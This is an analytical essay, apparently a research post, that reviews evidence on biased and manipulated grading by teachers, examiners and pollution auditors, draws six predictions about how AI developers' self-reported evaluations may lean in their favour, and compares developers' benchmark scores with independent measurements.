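Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored around the 65 cut-off before and after the 2011 ban, and used pupils with higher scores to allow for other changes over the same years. Directly comparing pupils with and without raised scores would have been misleading, as it would have been in Diamond and Persson's Swedish study. After the ban, the share of pupils around the cut-off who passed first time fell by 27.2 percentage points, and the share who graduated within four years fell by 4.6 points. If the lost passes caused the whole fall in graduation, a raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 4.6/27.2, or 17 percentage points.

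Most pupils with a raised score would have ended up in the same place without it. Out of every 100, by the researchers' estimates:

- about 50 would otherwise have retaken the exam, passed and graduated with the normal diploma
- about 23 would not have graduated either way
- about 17 graduated only because a teacher had raised the score
- about 10 missed out on advanced courses, which they would have taken after studying again for a retake

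The harm to the last group is less certain than the benefit to the 17. The estimated fall in advanced course-taking is 9.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to roughly 20 points. But the harm is plausible, because a raised score made pupils much less likely to retake the exam and lowered their chance of eventually reaching 75 by 14 percentage points. Failing had made some pupils learn the basics properly, especially in maths. In Sweden, by contrast, pupils whose marks teachers had raised got better grades in later courses.

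Across the city, the raised scores allowed about 1,000 more pupils to graduate each year, which increased the graduation rate among the pupils studied from 75.6% to 76.6%. They also narrowed the gap between Black and white pupils' graduation rates from 16.1 to 15.6 percentage points. These figures don't include any harm to other graduates, whose diplomas may have been worth less to employers as a result.

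### Cheating in Chicago

An earlier study, Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003), found that incentives did matter. It examined multiple-choice tests that Chicago's younger pupils took between 1993 and 2000. With no essays to mark generously, a teacher could inflate scores only by changing pupils' answers or helping them cheat. Jacob and Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and slumped the next, and in which many pupils had given the same unlikely run of answers. Either pattern can occur by chance, but honest classes rarely show both. Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

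In 2002 the city let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classes under controlled conditions. The classes they suspected most had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, twice the city average. When these classes were retested a few weeks later, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept all of their reading gains.

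In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, under threat of closure, and it soon began making low-scoring pupils repeat a year. Cheating then rose sharply in weak classes but not in average or strong ones, which were at little risk from either policy. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, the two policies together raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about one percentage point, a large increase compared with the average rate of 1.1%.

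The two cities probably differed because teachers who cheated in Chicago filled in pupils' answer sheets, while those in New York gave essays an extra point during a second look that the rules encouraged. Filling in an answer sheet is plainly fraud, and most teachers would need a strong reason to risk it. An extra point on an essay is easy to defend as a fair judgement. Easing the pressure on schools might therefore have reduced cheating in Chicago while doing little in New York. Chicago teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were also about 50% more likely to cheat, although schools had not assigned teachers to give the test at random.

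## Italy, England and India: who sends and who pays the outside examiner

In New York, outsiders took over the marking. In Italy, outsiders chosen by the national testing agency sat in the classroom during a test and then recorded the pupils' answers. English schools, by contrast, choose and pay the exam boards that mark their pupils' work, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire the auditors who measure their pollution.

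### Observers in Italian classrooms

The Italian agency INVALSI tests primary pupils in Italian and maths in their second and fifth years, at about seven and ten. In 2010 it sent observers, mainly retired teachers and teachers from non-primary schools, to 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 classes in each year group. The observers supervised the test and copied the pupils' answers onto the official sheets. In the other classes, a teacher from the same school who didn't teach the class supervised the test, then recorded the answers with the class teacher.

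INVALSI picked schools for observation at random, with larger schools more likely to be chosen. *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2013) compared observed classes with classes in schools that had no observer. The share of correct answers was 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower in the observed classes, depending on the year group and subject. That is 5.5 to 8.5% of the average score in schools without an observer. Most of the fall, 4.3 to 6.6% of the average score, was a direct effect on the observed class. The other 1.2 to 1.9% was a spillover from having an observer in the school, which also lowered scores in unobserved classes.

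The table gives the percentage of correct answers in fifth-year maths. The first column of figures is the actual average, and the other two are that average minus the estimated effects.

| Region | No observer in the school | Observer in another class | Observer in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 63.9 | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Centre | 64.0 | 63.3 | 61.0 |
| South | 66.8 | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| Italy | 65.1 | 64.3 | 61.5 |

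Southern schools appeared to be about three points ahead of northern ones when no observer was in the room, but were more than a point behind when one was.

To check whether the observer had simply unsettled the children, Bertoni and colleagues looked at how fifth-year pupils said they had felt. In schools without an observer, 19.2% said they had been so nervous that they couldn't find the answers, and the share was 0.9 percentage points lower in observed classes. Pupils in observed classes were also no more likely to say they had been anxious beforehand or had felt they were doing badly.

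Bertoni and colleagues also measured how much pupils' answers varied within a class. For each question they calculated:

variety = (1 − sum of the squared shares choosing each answer) / (1 − 1/number of possible answers)

For a question with four possible answers, the index of answer variety is 0 if everyone in the class picks the same answer and 1 if a quarter of the class picks each. If 80% pick one answer and 20% another, it is (1 − 0.68)/0.75, or 0.43. Copying, or a teacher reading out the answers, makes a class's answers more alike and so lowers the index. In the South, the index averaged 0.51 in schools without an observer and about 0.61 in observed classes. The rise in the North was a quarter as large.

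This evidence is weaker than it looks, because correct answers are all the same, so anything that lowers scores, including nerves, tends to make answers more varied. Weaker pupils lost more than stronger ones when an observer was present, but that doesn't settle much either, because they may gain most from cheating and may also be the easiest to unsettle. The questionnaire is better evidence. The observers' effect was also three and a half times as large in the South as in the North, which cheating explains more easily than nerves do.

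The spillover is harder to explain. INVALSI had told teachers in advance that the observer would stay with the chosen class, so those in other classes had little reason to fear a visit. Bertoni and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have held back to avoid embarrassing the colleague whose class was observed. The size of the spillover is also somewhat uncertain. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2016) found that observers within a school were much more likely to go to large classes, so the choice of class was not random. Bertoni and colleagues had allowed for class size, but the observed classes may have differed in other ways too. The estimate of the overall effect is more secure than its division into direct effect and spillover, because it depends mainly on the random choice of schools.

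### Copying the answer sheets

Angrist and colleagues traced much of the distortion to the period after the test, when teachers had to mark the open questions and copy every pupil's answers onto machine-readable sheets, usually after school and without extra pay. The researchers flagged classes with suspiciously high scores, little spread between pupils, few blanks or very similar answers. In maths, they flagged about 13 to 14% of classes in the South and 2% elsewhere. Sending an observer to a school cut the share of flagged classes by about three percentage points nationally and by about twice as much in the South. It also lowered average maths scores by 0.11 SD and Italian scores by 0.08 SD, counting the school's unobserved classes as well.

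Because INVALSI had assigned observers to schools at random, Angrist and colleagues could estimate how classes would have scored on each question with and without manipulation. Honest scores fell as the questions got harder, but manipulated scores stayed close to 100%. A teacher trying to raise scores without getting caught would probably have changed only the hardest answers. The researchers conclude that teachers had filled in whole sheets themselves to avoid the work of copying out students' answers.

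They doubt that pupils were responsible. Nobody told pupils their individual scores, so they had little to gain. Manipulation was also more common in small classes, although pupils should find it easier to cheat unnoticed in large ones. In the South, ten extra pupils in a class lowered the manipulation rate in maths by about five percentage points. Larger classes probably needed several teachers to copy the answers, so each could see what the others were doing.

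On this account, Italian teachers distorted the scores because too little depended on them. The results did not affect teachers' pay, schools' funding or pupils' progress, and teachers were hard to dismiss. In schools with an above-average share of permanent teachers, an observer lowered scores by 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 points in other schools. But a teacher who wanted her class to look good and didn't expect anyone to check would also have a reason to hand in a nearly perfect sheet. Bertoni and colleagues point out that schools could publish their results, and that many people expected the government to use them one day to judge teachers. The observer supervised the test and took over the copying, which removed the opportunity in either case.

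The false scores also distorted research on teaching. In the South, pupils seemed to do better in smaller classes, by about 0.1 SD for every ten fewer pupils. Once Angrist and colleagues accounted for manipulation, this advantage almost disappeared.

### Cameras in Romanian exam halls

Romania used cameras instead of visiting observers, and its exam had far more at stake. Pupils sit the baccalaureate at the end of secondary school, and universities select students mainly or entirely by the result. By 2010 bribery was routine. Pupils often pooled money to pay supervisors to ignore cheating or help with it, and richer families also bribed markers privately. At one school that year, police found 56 envelopes containing money and pupils' names.

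In 2011 the Romanian government threatened corrupt teachers with pay cuts and prison, and barred pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. It also recommended cameras in exam centres. Of the 42 counties, 25 installed them that year and the rest in 2012, when they became compulsory. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, used this delay to estimate how much cameras added to the effect of the threats. They found that cameras lowered marks in the written Romanian exam by 0.21 SD, overall baccalaureate marks by 0.31 SD, and the chance of passing by 9.5 percentage points.

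Each county decided when to install cameras, and those that waited were poorer on average and said they lacked the money. Borcan and colleagues adjusted for each county's usual results and its trend over time, but the comparison is still less reliable than one based on random assignment.

Marks also fell sharply in counties without cameras. The national average in written Romanian dropped from 7.02 out of 10 in 2010 to 6.15 in 2011. Borcan and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the threats, though these applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. As a check, they looked at the oral Romanian exam, which no longer counted towards the final mark, so nobody had a reason to pay a bribe for it. Oral marks did not fall, which makes it unlikely that the 2011 pupils were weaker.

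After a crackdown on bribery, the gap between poor pupils and the rest widened, even among pupils of similar ability, and cameras in exam halls reduced poor pupils' chances of entering an elite university. The researchers had expected poor pupils to gain. One likely reason they didn't is that the cameras could record cheating in the exam hall but not private payments to markers. The crackdown took away the help that a whole class could buy together, but richer families may still have been able to pay a marker.

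### Exam boards that compete for schools

Schools in England can choose between several exam boards, which depend on the fees schools pay. Anonymous marking stops a school from buying leniency for its own pupils alone, but the school can still choose a board with an easier syllabus or more generous grade boundaries. Boards may therefore compete for schools by lowering their standards for all pupils.

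After an inquiry lasting nearly a year, the House of Commons Education Committee concluded that competition between exam boards puts significant downward pressure on standards (UK Parliament, *Stop exam boards fighting to offer the easiest exam*, 2012). Schools needed good grades and boards measured their success by market share, so both could gain from an easier syllabus. FE Week, a newspaper for colleges, noted that the committee gave no specific examples of boards offering easier courses. The committee's conclusion therefore seems to depend more on the boards' incentives than on measured differences between their exams.

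Ofqual's *The administration of examinations for 15-19 year olds in England* (2012), the regulator's reply, agreed that the incentives "can put serious pressure on standards". The committee was most worried about syllabus content, but Ofqual said the pressure also affected exam design, qualification structure and grade boundaries. It cited GCSE geography, where it had recently had to deal with weaknesses in design and structure as well as content. Even Andrew Hall of AQA, one of the competing boards, had spoken of a "creep in grading standards".

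Ofqual's main remedy for lenient grading is a method called comparable outcomes, which uses pupils' earlier results to predict how many should get each grade. Suppose two boards have equally able pupils, and 20% of each board's pupils are predicted to get an A. If one board sets an easier paper and its pupils score ten marks higher, its boundary for an A should be about ten marks higher. A school would therefore gain no extra As by switching to the easier paper.

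The comparable outcomes method does little about easy content. If a syllabus leaves out a difficult topic, its pupils can still get the usual share of As without learning it. The method can also hide real improvement, because a better-taught year group will get similar grades to the previous one unless its earlier results already show the improvement.

The committee welcomed Ofqual's control of grading but wanted a single national syllabus in each subject, so that boards would compete on service and efficiency instead of content. It rejected a single national board because the change would be disruptive and might weaken innovation and control of costs. Ofqual also saw risks in a single board. It left the decision on national syllabuses to ministers and said universities would have to approve the content of new A-levels.

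Boards had other ways to win customers. They sold training seminars to teachers, and some examiners who wrote exam papers also wrote textbooks for the same syllabus. The committee saw this as a possible conflict of interest. Ofqual decided to restrict the seminars from September 2013, because schools should not be able to buy privileged information about exams. It also agreed to monitor changes in boards' market shares and find out whether they were linked to standards. Schools may leave a board because of poor service or high fees, so a change in market share is only a reason to look more closely.

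Cambridge Assessment's *Education Select Committee Inquiry* argues that competing boards maintain standards when a regulator supervises them properly. Cambridge Assessment owned one of the boards, OCR, so it had an interest in keeping the system. The committee also chose to keep competing boards, though it thought they needed much tighter limits.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Studies of schools provide little evidence about what happens when the organisation being tested chooses and pays its examiner, as AI developers sometimes do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this directly in a randomised trial. In Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hires its own auditor, which gives auditors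 a reason to please their clients.

The rules already limited an auditor to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what proper measurements would cost, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

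| Feature | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

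Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. The auditors' results had clustered just on the passing side of a cut-off, as had the scores given by New York's teachers.

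Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement cannot have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

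About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 SD. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories improved most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few extremely high readings at factories under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 SD.

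The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution from the start, before the researchers introduced pay for accuracy, so random assignment, central payment and repeat readings must together have had some effect. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the factories they audited rose by a further 0.26 SD relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped but doesn't prove it, because auditors had also just learned how accurate their first-year readings had been.

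The evidence on the repeat readings alone is weaker. At factories under the usual system, audit firms reported more accurately after the colleges unexpectedly checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. They think the auditors realised that someone might check their work at these factories too.

Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever factory they visited, yet their reports differed between the two systems. On average, the higher fee did not cover the extra cost of doing the work properly. The fee may still have mattered by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

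The trial did not test random assignment on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that it supports the other changes, because a factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if someone else pays. Repeat readings would also be a weak deterrent if leniency still won an auditor new clients. Conversely, random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take proper readings.

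Paying for accuracy also requires a reliable way to measure it. If two competent technicians measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get very different readings, that suggests one of them is wrong. But competent markers may disagree about an essay, as they did in Sweden, so a bonus for matching a second marker could reward teachers for guessing that marker's taste.

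## The school evidence compared, and what it predicts for AI

The cases are measured in different units, from exam marks to pollution readings, so averaging them would not make sense. The table lists them side by side.

| Case | Who marked | What the marker knew | What the marker stood to gain | Size of the gap | After a change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, school exams | The pupil's teacher | The pupil | Better results for the class | 0.05 to 0.18 SD against boys | No change studied |
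| Finland, leaving exam | A teacher at the pupil's school | The pupil's name | Nothing, as the mark didn't count | 0.06 SD against immigrant pupils, 0.005 SD against boys | No change studied |
| Denmark, leaving essay | An outside examiner | Part of the pupil's name | Nothing obvious | About 0.05 SD against boys, possibly zero | Hiding the pupil's sex had no clear effect |
| Stockholm University | University examiners | The student's name | Nothing obvious | 0.035 SD against women | Anonymous exams removed this gap |
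| England, age 11 | The pupil's teacher | The pupil, and usually the test result | Little | In English, 15% of pupils a level below the test and 9% above | No change studied |
| England, A-levels in 2020 | The pupil's teachers | The pupil and the school's past results | University places for pupils | About half a grade (0.4 SD) above earlier exam results | Exams returned in 2022, and grades fell as Ofqual had planned |
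| Sweden, national tests in 2018 | Mostly the pupil's teacher | Usually the pupil's name | Good grades, which attract pupils | School's mark higher on 38% of tests, lower on 19% | Little difference where schools hid only the names |
| New York, Regents exams | Teachers at the pupil's school | The score and the pass mark | Graduation for the pupil | 44% of near misses raised | A ban on re-scoring cut this by almost 80%, and outside marking nearly ended it |
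| Chicago, multiple-choice tests | Teachers handled the answer sheets | The pupils' answers | Safety from probation for the school | Cheating in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms | No change studied |
| Italy, primary tests | Teachers supervised and copied the answers | The pupils' answers | Less copying, or a class that looked good | 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points more correct answers | Observers removed this excess |
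| Romania, baccalaureate | Supervisors and markers | Who had paid | Bribes | Not measured directly | Cameras lowered overall marks by 0.31 SD |
| Gujarat, pollution audits | Auditors whom the factory hired | The legal limit | Repeat business | 29% of readings falsely within the limit | A package of new rules cut this to about 5% |

For Denmark, Stockholm and Italy, the last two columns use the same estimate because researchers measured the gap by what changed under the new rules.

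### How large the distortions are

Group bias is the smallest distortion in most of these cases, and its direction varies between studies. Sahlström and Silliman report that in Sweden alone, one study found that teachers gave non-native pupils lower marks, another found that teachers could be more generous to them, and a third found no difference. Rangvid cites a Swedish experiment that compared blind and ordinary marks for the same essays and found no bias by sex. *Grading bias and the leaky pipeline in economics* (Jansson and Tyrefors, 2022) cites earlier research on the entrance exams of elite French universities, which found that women got better marks than men in oral exams in the more male-dominated subjects.

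Some apparent group bias may also be a response to something else, such as pupils' behaviour. Lee and Newton describe an American study in which teachers seemed to favour girls, but the gap nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for how earlier teachers had rated each child's behaviour. Lee and Newton also wonder whether journals prefer studies that find a bias. If they do, the true biases are even smaller than the published ones.

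Teachers' leniency is larger than their bias against boys. Lavy gives average marks for 26 Israeli exams, and in 23 of them the school's average was higher than the state's. The median difference works out at about 0.35 SD, more than three times the typical bias, and in seven exams it was at least 0.5 SD. Some of that may be because the state examiners were severe. But it is close to the 0.4 SD by which English schools' grades in 2020 exceeded earlier exam results, and in both countries the teacher's mark counted towards a qualification. English teachers' marks for 11-year-olds did not count towards one, and they were slightly harsh, if anything.

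Cut-off manipulation is the largest distortion in scores near a cut-off, but it is nearly invisible elsewhere. New York's teachers raised 44% of near misses but only 6% of all scores. If each raised score went up by three points, the average over all exams rose by less than 0.2 points out of 100. Manipulation was also greater where the consequences were greater. Some state colleges and high schools used scores of 75 and 85 as entry requirements for courses, and Dee and colleagues found a little manipulation at those scores, but far less than at the pass marks.

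The harm each distortion does depends on how the marks are used. Uniform leniency does no harm to a university choosing between applicants, but it misleads an employer who wants proof of basic maths. Similarly, a customer comparing two AI models only needs them ranked correctly, but checking a model against a safety threshold requires its score to be accurate.

### Remedies that leave the marking in the school

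Outside marking is expensive and takes work away from the people who know the pupils. A cheaper option is to tell teachers exactly what to look for. David Quinn, an education researcher, describes a test of this in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He showed 1,549 American teachers a short piece of writing, supposedly by a boy in second grade, about his weekend. The boy's brother was named Dashawn in some copies, chosen at random, which suggested a Black author, and Connor in the rest, which suggested a white one.

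Teachers first judged whether the writing was at the level expected for the grade, with no further guidance. About 35% thought it was when the brother was named Connor and about 30% when he was named Dashawn, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then rated only how well the boy had recounted an event, on a four-step scale. About 37% gave it one of the top two ratings, whichever name they had seen.

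The result is encouraging, but every teacher used the vague scale first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of clear criteria from the effect of marking something twice. The second scale also had fewer steps and left out grammar, spelling and everything else that teachers might have weighed differently. Quinn warns that criteria may be less effective against teachers' feelings about pupils they know. Evidence from Finland gives some support to that worry. Teachers and outside examiners there both used a detailed scoring guide, yet a large gap for immigrant pupils still appeared in foreign languages.

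Another approach is to tell teachers about their own bias. *Revealing Stereotypes*, by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, studied Italian middle schools, where immigrant pupils got grades about 0.09 SD lower than native pupils with the same results on blind tests. Teachers took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort names and adjectives. Someone who is slower when immigrant names share a key with words like "smart" probably associates immigrants with the opposite. In a field experiment in about 100 schools, the researchers sent teachers their scores shortly before the end-of-term grades in a randomly chosen half of the schools, and shortly after in the other half.

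Teachers who could see their scores in time narrowed the grade gap between native and immigrant pupils by 0.35 points (0.27 SD) on a scale from 3 to 10. They gave immigrants about 0.2 points more and natives about 0.15 points less. These were mid-year grades, which teachers use more freely as a warning. The equivalent effect on end-of-year grades would be about 0.18 SD.

Even the smaller figure is twice the original gap of 0.09 SD. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that some teachers overcorrected, and the 2018 version of *Revealing Stereotypes* warned that the scores might also change the marking of teachers who had not been biased. A second experiment also suggests overcorrection. About 200 teachers marked ten tests online, with native or immigrant names attached at random. All had read a general message about bias, and half had also received their own stereotype score. On average,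 receiving the score had no further effect on marking, although it did change the marking of teachers with strong stereotypes. Among teachers with no measured stereotype who had read only the general message, the estimates imply that tests with immigrant names received 0.42 points more for equal work. Few teachers had no measured stereotype, so this figure is imprecise.

It is also unclear how well the association test identifies biased markers. Alesina and colleagues found a link between teachers' scores on the test and the grades they gave strong immigrant pupils. Quinn used a similar test and found no link, though only 675 of his teachers had valid scores.

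Neither remedy deals with leniency, since a teacher can apply clear criteria generously to everyone. Israel's education ministry has tried to address leniency since 1996 with a rule called differential weighting. According to Lavy, the ministry treats an exam as an outlier if the average mark given by the school is at least 20 points above its students' average on the state exam, or at least 10 below. If the odds of such a gap are one in 10,000, the school's mark counts for 30% of the final mark instead of the usual half. If the odds are one in a million, it counts for 10%.

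Suppose a school's pupils average 85 in its own exam and 65 in the state exam. If the two exams count equally, the final average is 75, ten points above the state exam average. If the school's exam counts for 30%, the final average is 71, and if it counts for 10%, the final average is 67, only two points above the state exam average. If outliers make up at least 8% of a school's exams, in two or more subjects and in two years out of three, a ministerial committee can bar the school from submitting any marks and announce the decision in the national press.

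The threat seems to affect behaviour. Lavy reports, on casual evidence, that teachers tend to copy the school exam mark unadjusted, partly to protect themselves from the rule and partly to avoid arguments with parents. But the largest gap in Lavy's list, 11 points in Bible studies, was still well within the rule's limit of 20. Because the rule compares only school averages, it also can't detect group bias. All of Lavy's evidence of bias comes from years when the rule was in force, and he has no data from earlier years to measure its effect.

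A second marker from the same school looks like a weak safeguard. In New York, two teachers rated each essay independently, and a third rated it if their scores were more than a point apart. The markers did not have to be the pupil's own teachers. Schools were following these instructions in the years when they raised so many scores that had fallen just below the pass mark.

### What insiders know

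The best argument for internal marking is that teachers see far more of a pupil's work than an examiner does. Rimfeld, Malanchini and colleagues, in *Teacher assessments during compulsory education are as reliable, stable and heritable*, tested whether this makes teachers' judgements useful. They used a study of more than 5,000 pairs of British twins, with teachers' assessments and national test results at ages 7, 11 and 14, and exam results at 16 and 18.

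The average correlation with exam results at 16 was 0.64 for teachers' assessments and 0.63 for the earlier tests. At 18, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.36 respectively. It is impressive that teachers' assessments predicted results about as well as the tests, because the results also came from exams, which should have favoured the tests. Rimfeld and colleagues conclude that teachers' assessments could replace some or all high-stakes exams.

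In their study, teachers' assessments explained 41% of the variance in grades at 16, and adding the tests raised this to 51%, leaving about half unexplained. On those averages, teachers' assessments accounted for about 80% of what they and the tests could predict together. Their summary puts this share at about 90%, but describes it as a share of all the variance in exam performance, which would make exams almost pointless.

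The study provides less evidence about bias. Teachers could usually see the test results first, which may explain some of their accuracy. A high correlation also doesn't rule out leniency or group bias. If two halves of the pupils did equally well later, a bias of 0.1 SD against one half would lower a correlation of 0.64 only to about 0.639.

So the study supports using teachers' marks to rank pupils, but leaves open whether those marks are too high. It also supports keeping both kinds of mark, since each added something to the other. Rimfeld and colleagues accept that schools need outside checks, and suggest testing random samples of pupils without notice. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar, and an AI developer's results could be checked the same way. The company's staff would still test everything, and outsiders would repeat a few of the tests without letting the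 company choose which.

### Six predictions

If AI companies behave like the schools and auditors in these cases, a comparison of their results with outside ones should show six things.

1. Developers' results lean in their favour more often than anyone fabricates them. The support is fairly good. Israeli, Swedish and New York marks all leaned upwards on a large scale, while outright cheating in Chicago was confined to a small minority of classrooms. Italy and Gujarat are the exceptions, with teachers filling in whole answer sheets and auditors probably inventing readings. In both places the honest work was tedious or underpaid and nobody was likely to check it. Fabrication should therefore be rarest where outsiders can easily repeat a test. The lean isn't inevitable either, as the English assessments at age 11 show, and developers' figures that scattered evenly around outside ones would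 count against the prediction.

2. The lean grows where marking needs judgement. Finland, Sweden and New York support this, and so does Quinn's experiment. Israel doesn't. The bias against boys there was smaller in literature than in physics or computer science. The support is good but not uniform. For AI, it implies larger gaps when people or another model grade open answers than when software checks whether a program runs. A company also uses judgement in choosing the instructions and the number of attempts, so a software-marked score can lean too.

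3. The lean gathers at thresholds with consequences. This has the strongest support of the six. It appeared in New York, Sweden, Israel and Gujarat, among teachers, state examiners and auditors, and it faded in New York at a pass mark that was losing its importance. Markers must know where the threshold is, however. A developer usually does, because it wrote the safety framework. With so few models there will be no spike of scores to find, so the evidence would have to come from individual decisions, such as a disputed result just short of a danger threshold or a threshold that a company rewrote after testing.

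4. Good intentions do not prevent it. New York's teachers apparently wanted to help pupils, and their marking hardly changed with the pressure on their schools. Dee and colleagues also cite a study of a bonus scheme for Israeli teachers, which had no effect on manipulation. In Italy, 81% of the teachers in the online experiment by Alesina and colleagues underestimated their own stereotypes. The support is moderate, since researchers mostly inferred the motives by ruling out others, and in Chicago the stakes clearly did matter. The prediction is only that sincere concern for safety is no guarantee. It doesn't imply that incentives are harmless.

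5. Moving the marking and barring selective re-runs help more than hiding names. New York provides strong evidence for the first half, though from one city. Hiding names, meanwhile, achieved little in Denmark, Sweden or Stockholm. It made no detectable difference at Roskilde University either, where *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* compared an exam in 2018, with names, and in 2019, without. But the two kinds of reform had different targets. Anonymity is a remedy for group bias, which was small to begin with, while the ban on re-scoring dealt with the pass mark. Outside marking has failed at a pass mark too, in Israel. The AI counterpart of re-scoring is to repeat a test only when the result disappoints, and a rule against that should do more than concealing from the grader which model wrote an answer.

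6. Evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays are less strict than those whom someone else assigns. This rests almost entirely on Gujarat. The trial there was randomised and the effect was large, but it tested a package of rules in a different industry. The schools add only the weaker evidence on English exam boards. As a prediction about AI it is plausible and thinly supported. It also says nothing about evaluators who take no money but depend on the developer for access.

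### Where the analogy is weak

Schools rarely control as much of their testing as an AI developer does. Even in Israel's school exams, the questions came from the state's question bank, and a second exam followed within weeks. A developer chooses its own tests and pass marks, and can change the model after a bad result and test it again. This leaves more room for bias than any teacher in the table had, which is a reason to expect larger gaps between internal and independent results in AI than in schools.

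The school estimates pool thousands of markers, who differed widely in both Finland and New York, so the average is a poor guide to any one AI company. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, one careful or careless company could reverse the overall result.

In the best school studies, both markers read the same script, and the outsider was at least as expert as the teacher. In AI, the outsider is likely to be less expert than the developer, and may have less time, a restricted version of the model and little knowledge of how to get the best from it. A gap between the developer's score and the outsider's can therefore be the outsider's mistake. An outsider who fails to draw out a dangerous ability will rate the model as safer than the developer does.

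AI evaluation also has no agreed syllabus. Two school marks are comparable largely because a ministry or exam board has defined the subject. Two teams testing an AI model's skill in biology may use different questions, tools and numbers of attempts, and both may be right. Someone has to repeat the developer's test under the developer's conditions before anyone can call the difference between their results a grading gap.

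AI developers also differ from schools in that a low score is sometimes the favourable one. High scores are favourable on tests of capability, as in schools, but low scores are favourable on tests of danger, even when both involve the same skill, such as finding flaws in software. A teacher has to do something to raise a mark, like finding another point in an essay. A developer can get a reassuring result on danger just by testing with less effort, which leaves nothing in the answers for a second marker to find. An outsider who re-marks the answers from a safety evaluation would therefore miss the most likely distortion, and would have to run the test again with more effort to detect it.

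## AI capability scores: developers' figures and outside measurements

Capability scores should be the easiest AI results to check, but few checks are published. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 developers' reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found an outside evaluation in only eight.

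### Two scores for the same model

The research institute Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared its scores with the developers'. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
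| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare. Six of the eight favour the developer, but eight coin tosses produce six or more heads about one time in seven. The average gap is 0.7 points, and Epoch's standard errors imply a margin of roughly two points either way. A typical inflation of five points on this benchmark is therefore very unlikely, but the comparison could easily miss an inflation of one or two points.

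*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) found a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, developers' figures averaged 5.0 percentage points higher than outsiders' (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

Part of this gap may come from how the scores were paired. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an AI model matched model and benchmark names across three databases and helped judge whether the test conditions were comparable. The project's own audit found 27 methodological problems, including a tendency to select reasoning variants of models. The same page gives 0.2 points as the typical gap, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The gaps are skewed to the right, so a minority of large ones may account for much of the average, as a minority of strongly biased teachers did in Finland.

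Outsiders also disagree with one another. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. In a broader count in the same paper, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a comparison. The threshold also doesn't account for chance variation, and the figures don't show whose score was higher.

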